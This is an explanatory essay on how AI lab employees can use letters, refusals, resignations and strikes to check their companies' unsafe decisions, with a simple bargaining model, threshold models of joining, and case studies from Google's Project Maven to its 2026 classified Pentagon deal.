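# Staff collective action as a check on AI developers, and its limits when systems are critical

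## What is staff collective action, and how can it check a company?

Staff collective action is anything that two or more employees do together to change an employer's decision, from signing a letter to going on strike. Most of it concerns pay, hours and working conditions. Computing workers have also used it to object to what their employers build and whom they sell it to. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) traces such action in the United States to the 1960s and 1970s, when Computer People for Peace protested against the Vietnam War at computing conferences.

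Employees have since used the same tactics at the leading AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some employees there think the systems they work on could do great harm to people outside the company. If those employees can make a dangerous decision too damaging to the company for management to go through with, they act as a check on it, roughly as a board or a regulator does. The strength of that check depends on their leverage, meaning their ability to make refusing a demand worse for the employer than granting it.

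### From an open letter to a strike

An open letter is the least risky form of collective action for both staff and the company. Signers risk their standing with a manager, and the company risks some bad press. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed one against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage (Belfield, *Activism by the AI Community*, 2020). Staff can also address a letter to the government instead of their employer. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

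A walkout is a short, announced stoppage, usually of hours or a day. In November 2018, Google workers walked out in protest over sexual harassment. Belfield puts the turnout at 20,000 employees and contractors, and thinks the walkout helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, whose contracts had kept such complaints out of court. Losing a day's work does little harm to a company of Google's size, but a walkout shows management how many people would stop work if the dispute got worse.

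In a refusal of work, staff stay in their jobs but decline a particular task or project. Because a refusal affects only the disputed project, it is easier to defend to colleagues, but it is also easier for the company to get around by giving the task to somebody else. It exposes each refuser by name. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that staff who want a union at Google DeepMind's London office hope to write a right to refuse work on ethical grounds into a collective agreement. However, people can only refuse work whose purpose they know. Sum and colleagues cite research that found software engineers were cut off from the later uses of their code because the industry builds its products in separate modules.

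When staff threaten to resign together, the company risks losing all the work the signers do. The signers lose very little if management gives way. If it doesn't, they must either leave, often giving up unvested shares, or stay and not be believed the next time they make a threat.

A recognised union, which the employer has to negotiate with, can strike for weeks or months. The strikers lose their pay and the company loses their work until the two sides settle. Winning recognition takes a lot of organising. Sum and colleagues explain that an American union normally has to win a majority in an election at the company, supervised by a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board. The Alphabet Workers Union, at Google's parent company, is a minority union. Its members pay dues and can campaign, but it cannot negotiate a collective agreement.

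This order is only a rough one. A letter that gets its signers sacked costs them more than an hour's strike would.

Acting alone is different from collective action, but it can also work. Sofia Liguori, a physicist and researcher at DeepMind, resigned because she believed that the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated killing. She then published an employment contract that barred researchers from disparaging DeepMind for life. According to Steinhorn, the company is looking to amend that clause, and employees still there think the bad publicity may have made management more careful with the union's organisers. Her account rests on Liguori and two anonymous supporters of the union. When one person resigns, a large employer can usually cover their work. A whistleblower, someone who passes on information about wrongdoing, depends on outsiders such as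 journalists or regulators to act on it. Collective action needs no outsider if enough people join, because losing their work affects the company directly. Liguori had been part of the union effort, so the organisers lost a member when she resigned.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of how people who are unhappy with an organisation choose between leaving, which he called exit, and staying to press for change, which he called voice. Customers face this choice when a product gets worse, and employees face it when they object to what their company is doing. In his scheme, loyalty leads some people to stay and press for change when they could easily leave.

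Exit and voice each have a weakness. Management often learns little from a resignation except that somebody was unhappy, and may be glad to see a persistent critic go. Exit also does little when the alternatives share the fault. If every carmaker sells unsafe cars, switching brands makes nobody safer. Similarly, a researcher changes little by quitting one lab because it is racing ahead and joining another that is racing just as hard. Voice lets people state their objection exactly, but management can ignore it without consequence.

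Voice backed by possible exit avoids some of these problems. The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder modeled this formally in 2017 for citizens facing a government. In their model, the government takes something away, and the citizen then leaves, protests or puts up with it. The government gives way only if it needs the citizen to stay and the citizen would lose less by leaving than by giving up what was taken. The model applies fairly directly to employment. A researcher whom the lab needs, and who could have an offer from a rival within the week, meets both conditions. An engineer on an H-1B visa may not meet the second because, as Sum and colleagues point out, the visa ties a foreign worker's right to stay in the United States to the employer.

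That model assumes the protesters have already organised, and easy exit may make organising harder. Hirschman thought that exit weakens voice, because departures relieve the pressure that would otherwise drive complaint. People with nowhere else to go have more reason to do the slow work of organising, and colleagues who have spent years together find it easier to trust one another. Lab staff may therefore be strong as individuals but poor at acting as a group. A small British survey that Belfield cites fits this, though it hardly proves it. In that survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, against 5% of tech workers in general. These figures don't show whether any of the products changed.

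Staff can add to the checks that boards and regulators provide, mostly because they have better information and get it sooner. A board meets a few times a year and learns about the company largely from the executives it is meant to supervise. A regulator needs a law to enforce and some way of finding out what happened. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, adds that governments often have reasons to rely on powerful AI companies rather than constrain them, because they see the technology as a source of national strength. Reis concludes that action by AI workers should complement regulation. Reis argues from political theory and does not measure how often staff succeed, but the point about information seems right, because the people who run the tests see the results months before any outsider could.

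Staff can also be wrong, and many of them own shares in the company they would be checking. In 2018, two Google employees who circulated a letter against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, raised another problem. They complained in an email that Belfield quotes that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### What counts as an unsafe AI decision

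An unsafe AI decision here means a company's choice to train, release or sell an AI system that some of its staff think is dangerous to others, or to loosen the safeguards on such a system. Staff and the company can be in dispute over the decision even if the staff are wrong about the danger.

Staff might object to a company's decisions about training and releasing models. For example, a lab's own tests might show that a new model can help an amateur break into hospital computers, and managers might release it anyway because a rival is about to launch. Or managers might start training a larger model before anyone has worked out how to control the current one. A training run needs skilled people for months, so staff who object have time to act and can withhold their work.

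Selling a model for a dangerous use is the kind of decision that led Liguori to resign. Staff may object to the customer even if they are happy with the model itself. Such a sale can also be harder to stop by refusing work, because the model already exists and a customer who needs no special engineering may need only an account.

A company might weaken oversight by switching off a system that monitors its AI agents, arguing that it slows them down, or by taking away a safety team's power to delay a release. Very few people may know about such a change, and it may take only an afternoon to make.

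### Who could withhold what

Researchers design new models and work out how to train them, so they can hold back a company's progress by withholding their work. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2019 that individual researchers had a lot of power because "there aren't enough researchers to go around", a remark Belfield opens with. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn still believe researchers have this power. They told her that the company worries about losing people and has had no layoffs in years. They also want to organise soon, before employers can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

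Engineers who keep the service running maintain the servers, repair faults, fix security holes and respond to alarms at night. A company would notice their absence soonest, but they may also be easier to replace than researchers, at least for routine tasks. Belfield warned in 2020 that bargaining power could shift if AI companies moved from research to applying existing methods, because that work might require less skill.

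Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and watch for misuse. If a release needs their approval, they can hold it up by refusing to sign off. Otherwise, stopping work removes a precaution while the product stays on sale.

Contractors are the group outsiders most often forget. Reis uses "AI workers" for researchers and engineers only, which suits an argument about who shapes the technology, but a lab also depends on people it does not employ. Sum and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have relied on workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines to label training data. Those workers could withhold the labels. Security guards can make an office hard to use, although staff may still be able to work from home. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that in September 2026 some 14,000 agency guards, who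 protect the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, authorised a strike over their own contract. The week before, Anthropic had told its San Francisco staff to work remotely for two days after the guards' employer warned of a strike, although the union denied having threatened one.

Few people in American computing jobs belong to a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports 239,000 members among 6.5 million employees in computer and mathematical occupations in 2025, or 3.7%, the same share as the year before. The same data imply a rate of about 10.3% for the rest of the workforce. Among older technical services, the rate was 17.8% in utilities and 9.6% in telecommunications. The figures average eleven months of data because a government shutdown stopped the October survey. The occupational group also includes programmers at banks and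 public agencies as well as at technology companies, so the rate inside AI labs could be quite different.

Pay is probably part of the reason. Across the whole workforce, full-time union members have higher median earnings than non-members. In computing their median is lower, at $1,665 a week compared with $2,045 for non-members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The comparison ignores differences in employer, age and region, so it does not show that joining a union lowers a programmer's pay. But a well-paid engineer will not see many unionised colleagues earning more.

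### Running a service and building the next model

Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance, though she added that a strike was not close. Belfield made a similar point about technology companies in general. The argument concerns maintaining systems, which is one half of what a lab does.

Work at an AI developer includes running a service, which keeps a released model available to the people who already use it, and building the next model through research, data gathering, training and testing. If staff stop running the service, customers are affected as soon as something breaks and nobody repairs it. Nobody outside the company relies on the next model yet, so stopping work on it delays a launch and mainly hurts the company, which loses time to its rivals.

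The difference between stopping development of an AI system and stopping its operation matters most when the system is critical, meaning that people or institutions depend on it so heavily that stopping it would cause serious harm. The law in many countries separately defines a related category, the essential service. A hospital might, for example, rely on a model to sort emergency patients after letting go of the staff who used to do it. Patients would not be affected that night if the lab's researchers stopped work on the next version, but some might wait too long for treatment if the engineers who run the present version stopped work and it failed.

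Many jobs include work on both sides of this line. The same engineer may repair the live service and prepare training runs, and could refuse the second task while continuing the first. For safety staff, the split is between testing a model still in development and monitoring the live one for misuse. If they stop monitoring, the hospital's system keeps running, but fewer people are looking for signs that something has gone wrong.

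## When does a threat to withhold work change a company's decision?

Staff leverage is a form of bargaining power, the ability to make the other side accept your terms. In *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, Dau-Schmidt and Ellis explain this power by what each side would lose if they failed to agree. A party is stronger the more it can make the other side lose and the less it loses itself. In a strike, the employer can limit its losses by stockpiling goods or bringing in replacements, and can add to the strikers' losses by making those replacements permanent. Governments shift the balance when they allow or forbid such moves. For example, a ban on permanent replacements strengthens the union by making strikes less risky for workers.

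### The condition for giving way

Most economic models of bargaining have one union and one employer arguing over wages. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis call these models caricatures, though useful ones. An even simpler caricature will do for a threat over an unsafe AI decision. Management gives way when

p × L > V

Here p is the chance that staff carry out the threat and stick to it, L is what the company would lose if they did, and V is what the decision is worth to the company. Multiplying p by L gives the loss management should expect if it refuses. All three values are management's estimates, so p is low if management doesn't believe the staff, even when they are serious.

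Suppose 200 engineers threaten to leave unless their company drops a contract worth $50 million. Each departure would cost the company $1 million in hiring, delay and lost knowledge, so L is $200 million. If management puts p, the chance that the engineers will leave, at 0.1, the expected loss is $20 million and the company keeps the contract. If management puts p at 0.4, the expected loss is $80 million and the company drops it. The decision changes at p = 0.25, where the expected loss equals the value of the contract.

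Now suppose the contract is worth $500 million. Even if management were certain that all 200 engineers would leave, it would give up $200 million to keep $500 million, so the threat fails even at p = 1 and more determination won't help. To change the decision, the engineers would need to recruit more people, recruit people who would cost the company more to lose, or find a way to make the contract worth less.

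Belfield suggested in 2020 that AI staff had become something like a veto player, meaning someone who has to agree before things can change. Managers and the US government had apparently thought they could decide on military AI between themselves, then found that employees had to agree too. On the numbers above, though, the same 200 people can veto a $50 million contract but not a $500 million one.

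The example assumes that the company can still carry out the contract after the engineers leave. If they are the only people who can do the work, the company loses the contract too, and the condition becomes p × (L + V) > V. The threat against the $500 million contract then succeeds once p exceeds about 0.71. This is a good reason to refuse the disputed work itself when nobody else can do it.

V covers more than revenue. Managers may fear that giving way once will invite more demands, which makes any single decision more valuable to them. Staff can also lower V by argument, for instance by convincing managers that a release will end in an accident or a lawsuit. Belfield treats AI researchers partly as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised authority who share beliefs about a problem and a policy aim. Such communities tend to be persuasive when an issue is prominent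 but uncertain, and when they get involved before the terms of the debate are settled. A letter from experts can therefore change a decision without making a threat. It is hard to tell afterwards whether a company gave way to an argument or a threat, since most managers would rather say that staff had persuaded them.

The condition does not include what staff would lose by acting, but that loss has a large effect on p. Once management has refused, the engineers in the example can no longer stop the contract by leaving, so they would be leaving mainly to keep their word. Management can work this out too, so it is more likely to believe a threat from people who already have other job offers, or who have promised to leave so publicly that staying would embarrass them.

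Giving warning raises p by letting more people join, but it can also lower L. In research on the American steel industry, Reck describes how buyers stockpile steel before a threatened strike so that they can keep producing during it. An AI company with two months' notice could finish a training run early, train managers to do the on-call work or hire contractors.

### How many people will join

The chance that a threat is carried out depends on how many people join, and each person's choice depends on everyone else's. A company can easily sack three people who refuse a task, but sacking 3,000 would be very costly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models choices like this one. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. Strikes are one of its examples. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have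 higher thresholds than tenured ones, because they risk more by joining early.

Granovetter's main illustration is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 join in. Granovetter then changes one person's threshold from 1 to 2. This raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot now ends with a single participant because nobody is willing to be second.

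In general, if r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and people stop joining when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds are spread, is 12, his equation has people stop joining at about four in every hundred. If it is 13, everybody joins. The average person is equally willing in both crowds, but the second has slightly more people at the bold end, and they bring in the rest.

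A lab where nobody has signed anything may therefore have many employees who would sign if a few others went first. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does. His warning applies both to managers who take silence for contentment and to organisers who take a long list of signatures for deep commitment.

Under the model, an employer can also stop an action by discouraging only a few people, if those people would have gone first. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, list retaliation, rule changes and disruption among the methods that American employers use against union drives. A dismissal can raise other employees' thresholds even if the employer had another reason for it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI fired three employees at the start of October 2026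 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Colleagues who were thinking of speaking up might well have become more careful, whether or not the allegations were true.

Office workers, unlike the people in Granovetter's square, can't see how many others have joined unless somebody tells them, which is a large part of why open letters publish a running count. Someone who will sign only after 500 others needs to know when the count reaches 500. Verifying names keeps out fakes, and publishing them helps people who care more about who has signed than how many, such as a junior engineer waiting for a team leader. Anonymous signatures are safer to give, so a letter that allows them may collect more, but management learns less from them about who would leave. Organisers can also collect names privately and publish them only once they have enough, so that nobody has to sign publicly before others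 do.

Some evidence suggests that strikes spread between people who know one another. *Social Networks and the Spread of Strikes* combines records of American strikes from 2021 to 2024 with data on Facebook friendships between counties. Strikes spread mainly along these ties, more than between neighbouring places or within industries. However, the data are for counties rather than individual employees, and friends in two counties may simply have similar grievances.

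The simple version of the model assumes that nobody who joins a strike drops out. Real strikers go back to work when their savings run low, and an employer can offer a few key people a bonus to return. Each person who goes back makes it riskier for the others to stay out, so a strike can unravel the same way it grew. A strike that 80% of staff join but abandon within a week may do less harm to the company than management feared.

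### How much the company would lose

The company's loss depends on who stops work as well as how many do. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguishes associational power, which workers get from organising, from structural power, which they get from their place in the economy. Structural power can come from a tight labour market or from a strategic location in an important industry. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, calls the first marketplace bargaining power and the second workplace bargaining power.

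Workers have marketplace power when their skills are scarce, when unemployment is low or when they can live for a while without a wage. They have workplace power when they work in a tightly connected process, where a stoppage at one point halts work at many others. One kind of power can grow while the other shrinks. Silver describes how the assembly line reduced the skill needed for factory work, which made workers easier to replace, but also let a small group at one point on the line stop a whole plant.

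L is roughly the loss per day multiplied by the number of days the company takes to replace the missing staff. The loss per day depends mostly on their position in production, and the number of days depends on how scarce they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing the engineers who repair a live service costs $5 million a day, but managers can replace them in ten days, for a total loss of $50 million. Losing a research team might cost only $500,000 a day but take 200 days to put right, for a total of $100 million. Losing the researchers would cost the company more, but the repair engineers would probably get a quicker answer because each day without them costs ten times as much.

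The idea that a worker's position matters separately from skill goes back at least to the American economist John Dunlop. According to *In Search of Worker Strategy* (Moody, 2023), Dunlop dealt with unofficial strikes for the National War Labor Board during the Second World War and concluded that a strategic worker need not be skilled. The historian John Womack gives the example of janitors, whose skills are not scarce but without whom a large office building soon becomes impossible to work in.

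The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure this, which he called positional power. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. One can use them to trace a stoppage from, say, electricity to steel to cars, and estimate how much of the economy a group of workers could disrupt. In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike*, Perrone (1983) examined whether workers with more of this power also struck more. Moody reports that Perrone was surprised to find that position had some effect on wages but little on the tendency to strike. Moody suggests, as one explanation, that the threat was enough. If both sides can see that p × L is greater than V, the employer concedes without a strike, so a count of strikes is a poor guide to who has leverage.

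Wallace, Rubin and Griffin (1989), in *The positional power of American labor, 1963–1977*, applied the same approach to the United States, measuring how far a stoppage in one industry would disrupt others. Industry is a crude unit for studying an AI lab, because researchers, repair engineers and security guards may all count as part of the same industry. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a conference paper from August 2026, measures occupations instead of industries. It combines American input-output tables with data on which occupations each industry employs to estimate how much other work depends on each occupation and whether that occupation links parts of the economy that would otherwise have little contact.

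Bloesch, Larsen and Taska (2022) argue that individual workers have "hold-up power" when they fill a distinct position, production suffers badly if that position is empty, and they learned their skills in the job and could not easily use them elsewhere. They estimate this power by occupation, using Danish records to measure how workers' deaths affect their firms' profits. Deaths are useful to study because firms don't choose them, whereas firms often let people go for reasons connected with profits. An engineer who has spent three years learning the quirks of one lab's training system might fit their description. A star researcher whom every rival wants to hire fits it less well, because the researcher's skills are valuable elsewhere and the leverage they give comes mostly from scarcity.

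Workers in strategic positions can also harm their colleagues. After the car workers' union won recognition at General Motors in 1937, people in key departments staged many unofficial strikes. These strikes worked well for those who took part, but Moody cites the historian Nelson Lichtenstein's view that they could destroy solidarity among the other workers, especially when a strike in one department led to layoffs in another. Moody also notes that governments are more likely to step in as an industry becomes more strategic.

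The same threatened loss worries some employers much more than others. Kallas (2025), in *What If You Mobilize Effectively and Still Do Not Win?*, compares two strikes by American healthcare workers in which the unions drew on several sources of power but got different results. He attributes the difference mainly to the employers' resources rather than anything the unions did. Two strikes are too few to settle the matter, but employers' resources probably matter at AI companies too. A stoppage that would barely affect Google could bankrupt a start-up with six months of cash.

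### How AI staff stand in 2026

Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list five economic factors that determine who has more bargaining power: the nature of the product, the technology of production, general economic conditions, the structure of bargaining and the employees' commitment to acting together. Belfield applied these to AI staff in 2020 and thought all but the structure of bargaining favoured the staff. That still looks about right for the most sought-after researchers, but it is much too hopeful for most other employees of technology companies.

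Strikers have more leverage when their employer cannot stockpile its product. No company can store next week's chatbot answers, but a trained model can keep serving customers after its researchers have left, so this leverage mostly helps the people who run the service. Belfield thought that public opinion and the need for constant maintenance both favoured staff. He expected a company that sells to the public, such as Google, to worry more about bad publicity than Palantir, a data company that relies on large clients. Bad publicity may also matter less to an AI lab as it earns more of its money from governments and large businesses.

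Belfield judged that the technology of production favoured staff in 2020, because AI companies needed highly skilled people and could not keep going with a skeleton crew. Curi reports that the leading labs still can't build better models without highly specialised researchers. If AI systems take over more of the work, this judgement may become outdated sooner than Belfield's others.

Economic conditions now differ across the AI workforce. When Belfield was writing, estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. He expected universities to train many more, which would weaken staff's bargaining position unless demand grew as fast. For the top researchers, demand has grown faster than supply. In 2025, according to Curi, competition between companies pushed pay packages for the most elite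 researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Such pay suggests that replacing one of these people would be slow and very expensive, but it doesn't measure L directly, because the company stops paying anyone who leaves.

Other technology workers are worried about keeping their jobs. Meta sent layoff notices to 8,000 people in 2026, a tenth of its staff. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that union leaders took a petition to Google's chief executive in July, asking for guaranteed severance and an end to performance quotas. It had about 1,500 more signatures than the 2018 letter against Project Maven. But a large number of signatures is not enough to threaten a company that is already trying to shrink, since it may lose little when unhappy employees resign and might even save the severance pay.

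Researchers may be able to win concessions like one Curi describes, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. V was small in this case, since giving up a political donation matters little compared with losing people whom rivals would pay very large sums to hire. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI says the progress of its own technology drives its policy, and Curi's sources add that executives were also responding to a wider political backlash. Neither decision would have meant giving up a product, so they are weak evidence of whether researchers could stop a valuable release.

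The structure of bargaining still favours employers. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis attribute this largely to size, since a large employer can outlast a small union. Belfield pointed to the lack of unions and to non-disclosure agreements, which can stop people from voicing concerns even after they have left. Union membership is still rare, and some contracts, like the one Sofia Liguori published, still restrict what people may say. Yet Curi describes top researchers arguing about the AI race on social media under largely freewheeling company policies, so they seem quite free to give their opinions. Giving outsiders evidence, such as an internal test result, is much riskier, and outsiders would need that evidence to judge whether a decision is unsafe.

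Belfield wondered whether newcomers would share the outlook and commitment of a community whose members had attended the same small conferences for years. Later accounts disagree. Reis wrote in 2025 that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened, citing some evidence that large AI companies were taking on more military work with less opposition from staff. A year later, Curi described something close to an uprising. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

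Both accounts could be right, because they are mostly about different disputes. Reis wrote about military work at large AI companies, and Curi mainly about safety and regulation at a few labs. A researcher might sign a letter about safety testing after seeing only ten colleagues sign, but never sign one against a defence contract.

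## What have tech workers' campaigns over AI contracts achieved?

Tech workers have stopped some AI contracts, but companies have often worked around their concessions or later reversed them. Google is the best example because its staff have used the same tactic twice over contracts with the same customer. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter opposing an AI contract with the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026, hundreds signed a letter opposing another Pentagon contract, and Google agreed to the contract within hours.

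### Project Maven, 2018

The Pentagon set up the Project Maven team in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's share of the work as a $9 million contract to build software that could interpret drone images. Many people saw the contract as a trial run for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract.

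Google's involvement became public in March 2018. In April, employees signed a letter asking management to cancel the contract and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. Belfield reports 3,000 signatures and Boag and colleagues report 4,000. The figures probably differ because people kept signing. Executives debated the contract with some of the letter's writers in front of the staff, but this settled nothing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that several employees resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published a set of AI principles, which included a promise not to build weapons or other technology meant mainly to injure people.

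Nine software engineers at Google may have worried management more than the thousands who signed. They refused to build an "air gap", which Google needed to compete for secure government work. It would have physically separated the machines that held government data from all of Google's other machines. The nine were influential, and Boag and colleagues write that the company did not want to alienate them or work around them.

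Their refusal also made Maven worth less to Google. The contract was small, and Google probably wanted it mainly as a way to win larger ones. Without an air gap, Google would have been at a serious disadvantage when bidding against Amazon and Microsoft for those larger contracts. It dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October 2018.

There is good reason to think staff caused this result. The Pentagon wanted the work to continue, no law required Google to stop, and the company gave way about three months after the project became public. Journalists and outside campaigners added to the pressure, but unlike staff, they could not withhold their work from Google.

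Staff won less than they had asked for. They wanted Google to build nothing for war; the principles ruled out weapons but still allowed much other military work. Google also kept providing cloud support for Maven through another contractor. The campaign therefore affected Google's own work more than the Pentagon's capabilities.

The promise about weapons lasted until February 2025, when Google quietly removed it from its public website (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). That was more than six and a half years, quite long for a promise that Google could drop whenever it liked. It is hard to know how much the promise achieved in that time, because companies seldom announce the contracts they decide not to seek.

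### The classified deal, 2026

In April 2026 Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signers telling Pichai that AI systems can concentrate power and do make mistakes.

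The signers' main practical objection was that Google can't see what the military does with the model on a classified network, because the network has no connection to Google's own systems. They thought this would leave trust as the only safeguard against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

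Google signed the agreement a few hours after the letter came out, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful purpose", and critics told Nolan that this wording sets few enforceable limits.

Management had heard the objections before the letter. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had spent months trying to stop the deal from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he describes taking the matter to Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and then messaging the chief executive directly. He also drafted limits and oversight rules for government AI contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. He writes that nobody at Google evaluated the draft, and that senior managers kept insisting the company would not give in to the Pentagon. This is one side of the story,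 from someone who lost the argument, but it suggests that Google's managers knew the case against the deal when they signed it.

Some staff left afterwards. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the company's military contracts. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, had begun her protest the day after Google announced the deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she combined sick leave with holiday so that she could stop working. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the BBC found other staff had left or were preparing to. These departures put little pressure on Google because staff left one at a time and after the company had signed.

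### What changed at Google

Refusing the Pentagon had become much riskier for a company by the time Google signed in 2026. In 2018 Google gave up a $9 million contract and a better chance at some larger ones. But when Anthropic became the only leading lab to refuse terms similar to those Google later signed, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. By signing, Google avoided the risk of the same treatment, which could have lost it business with every company that does defence work.

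Google already had rivals willing to work with the Pentagon in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft wanted its cloud business. But by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks. Nolan names OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that accepted terms like Google's. These agreements probably made threats to resign less believable, because staff who objected had few other leading labs to go to.

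Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. This is plausible for most of the company but less so for elite researchers. Senior DeepMind researchers were among those who signed, but management may have judged that most of them would stay. The number of signatures also suggested less support than in 2018. It was about a fifth of the lower count for the Maven letter, and Google already had 140,000 employees by 2021.

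Google had also fired employees who campaigned against its work for the US border agency in 2019, and more after sit-ins over an Israeli contract in 2024. Emily Mazo, who studies tech labour at Columbia University, told Tech Policy Press that workers who protested over social issues between about 2014 and 2019 had mostly faced retaliation or been ignored. Many then began organising over their own working conditions. Fear of dismissal may also have kept some names off the 2026 letter.

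The work also differed. Maven needed new software, and Google had yet to build the air gap it needed for larger military projects, so a few engineers could delay the work by refusing to do it. By 2026 Gemini already existed. Someone still had to get it running on classified networks, but there was probably less new work to refuse and more people who could do it. Staff had less time, too. They published their 2026 letter on the day of the signing, whereas in 2018 they had about three months between learning of the contract and Google's decision, long enough for the protest to escalate from a letter to resignations and refusals.

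All of this changed together, so two cases cannot show which change mattered most. The treatment of Anthropic and the lack of new work to refuse seem the most important, because neither depends on how many people signed. A letter with 3,000 names might well have failed in 2026 too. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and had always meant "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". By 2026, staff would have had to make the projects very hard to continue.

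### Other campaigns

The table compares the two Google letters with five other campaigns. The 2018 walkout was about sexual harassment, not a contract, but it was by far the largest action by staff at a leading AI company.

| Campaign | What staff wanted | Who took part | What the company did | How long the concession lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build technology for war | 3,000 to 4,000 signers, nine engineers who refused work, several who resigned | Let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons | Google removed the promise in February 2025 |
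| Facial recognition, Amazon, 2018 | Stop selling it to police | 500 signers | Paused police use for a year in June 2020 | Amazon made the pause indefinite in May 2021 |
| Project Dragonfly, Google, 2018 | Drop a censored search engine for China | Signers of an open letter and at least one senior scientist who resigned | Cancelled the project | Still cancelled in 2025 |
| Walkout, Google, 2018 | Better handling of sexual harassment, for contractors too | 20,000 employees and contractors | Ended forced arbitration for full-time staff | No sign of a reversal by early 2020 |
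| Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon, from 2021 | Withdraw from a cloud contract with Israel's government | Hundreds of signers, and sit-ins at Google in 2024 | Kept the contract; Google dismissed protesters | No concession |
| Israeli military services, Microsoft, 2025 | Stop supplying the Israeli military | Protesters, including an engineer who interrupted the chief executive's keynote speech | Withdrew some services from one military unit in September | Too early to say |
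| Classified Pentagon deal, Google, 2026 | Refuse the deal | More than 600 signers and some who later resigned | Signed the same day | No concession |

Amazon's pause on police use of facial recognition has lasted better than Google's promise about weapons, but staff played a smaller part in it. Since 2016, researchers had published work on how police used the technology and how badly it performed on women and people with dark skin. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a coalition of 48 civil rights groups asked Amazon to stop selling its system to governments. The 500 employees who wrote to the company in June cited the ACLU's work.

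Amazon did not pause sales to police until two years after the staff letter, when tens of millions of people were protesting over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM had announced the day before that it would leave the business. The letter may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the protests and IBM's decision prompted the pause. Once IBM had left, other sellers had less business to lose by following. Google was in the opposite position in 2026, when nearly all its rivals were signing contracts.

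Google kept Dragonfly, its planned search engine for China, secret, so most employees could not object until the press reported it in August 2018. Staff then wrote an open letter, and Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values". Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, counts the project's cancellation as a success for workers. They probably deserve much of the credit, but the search engine also needed the Chinese government's approval. If Google doubted that it would get that approval, it gave up less by cancelling than it seemed to.

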